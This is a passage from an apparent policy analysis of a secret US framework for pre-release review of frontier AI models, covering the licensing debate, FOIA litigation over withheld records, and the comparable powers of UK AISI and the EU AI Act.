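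The main reply, made in a Just Security article, is that the framework is voluntary on its face and that the administration couldn't lawfully have made it mandatory without a statute, because the courts would quickly stop a permit system that lacked one. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics, in *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), praised the order for rejecting mandatory licensing, though he warned on the day of signing that it could turn into gatekeeping in practice. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) argued instead that the order had the right structure but should have been mandatory.

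The legal reply is weaker than it looks, because a power can be effective even if it is unlawful. Anthropic complied with Commerce's controls within hours, and Commerce lifted them after 18 days. A court would have had to act very quickly to help, and a company that depends on the government's goodwill for its next release has good reason not to sue.

"Licensing" describes some of these events better than others. Anthropic needed an actual licence between 12 and 30 June. OpenAI agreed to a request, and no legal order to the company is publicly known, so the claim that it had no real choice is plausible but unproven. Outsiders don't know whether models released since August needed anyone's approval.

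The arrangement is worse for developers than an ordinary licence in one respect, because they haven't seen the standard they must meet. Someone applying for a driving licence can read the rules, practise for the test and appeal against a mistake. Since developers can't design a classifier to fit an unseen standard, their safest course is to block more than necessary.

### A framework that the public can't read

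The administration said it had finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House wouldn't disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found the framework still unpublished in September.

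Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on 1 September. Its complaint is that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release products and which customers get them, without oversight from Congress (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government produced 132 pages in mid-September. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, describes the framework as only "very partly" revealed.

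On 30 October, the government refused to release the central documents, despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The government still had to list what it was withholding, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the list.

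| Withheld records | Pages | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May |
| 28 messages to AI laboratories, naming trusted partners cleared for early access | 46 | 25 June to 17 September |

The messages are the most informative entry because they show that the government had begun clearing particular customers for particular models at least five weeks before the framework was finished. This supports the part of Conner's argument about who gets a model early. It is weaker evidence about public releases, because a developer might be free to ignore the list, or to launch to everyone after the early period.

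The framework is only seven pages long, which is probably too short for a detailed procedure for testing safeguards, although it could refer to other classified documents. The government justified the secrecy partly by saying that disclosure could gravely damage national security, and said that the partners' names came from confidential customer lists. Secrecy about customers and the classified benchmark is easy to defend, but it is harder to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing how many days a review lasts, who makes the decision or how a company can challenge it.

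No court ruling on the refusal had become public by early November. By the start of December there was still no sign of the text, and developers were still releasing models under rules their customers couldn't read.

### Britain and the European Union

UK AISI has even less formal power than the department that houses its American counterpart. It cannot delay a release, even if it finds a serious weakness. The White House's request in September showed that the institute's access depends on the US government as well as on the developers.

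The EU has the clearest legal powers. Under its AI Act, as adopted in 2024, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model and require the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a developer that doesn't comply. Enforcement was due to begin in August 2026, too late for the events of June, and the Commission had gained access to Mythos by agreement with Anthropic, as PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports.

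To withdraw a model like Fable 5, the Commission would have to act under a published law, and the developer could challenge the decision in the EU's courts. The process would probably take longer than a single evening, which would be a serious drawback if a bypass were as dangerous as American officials feared, but a considerable advantage if it were as minor as Anthropic said.
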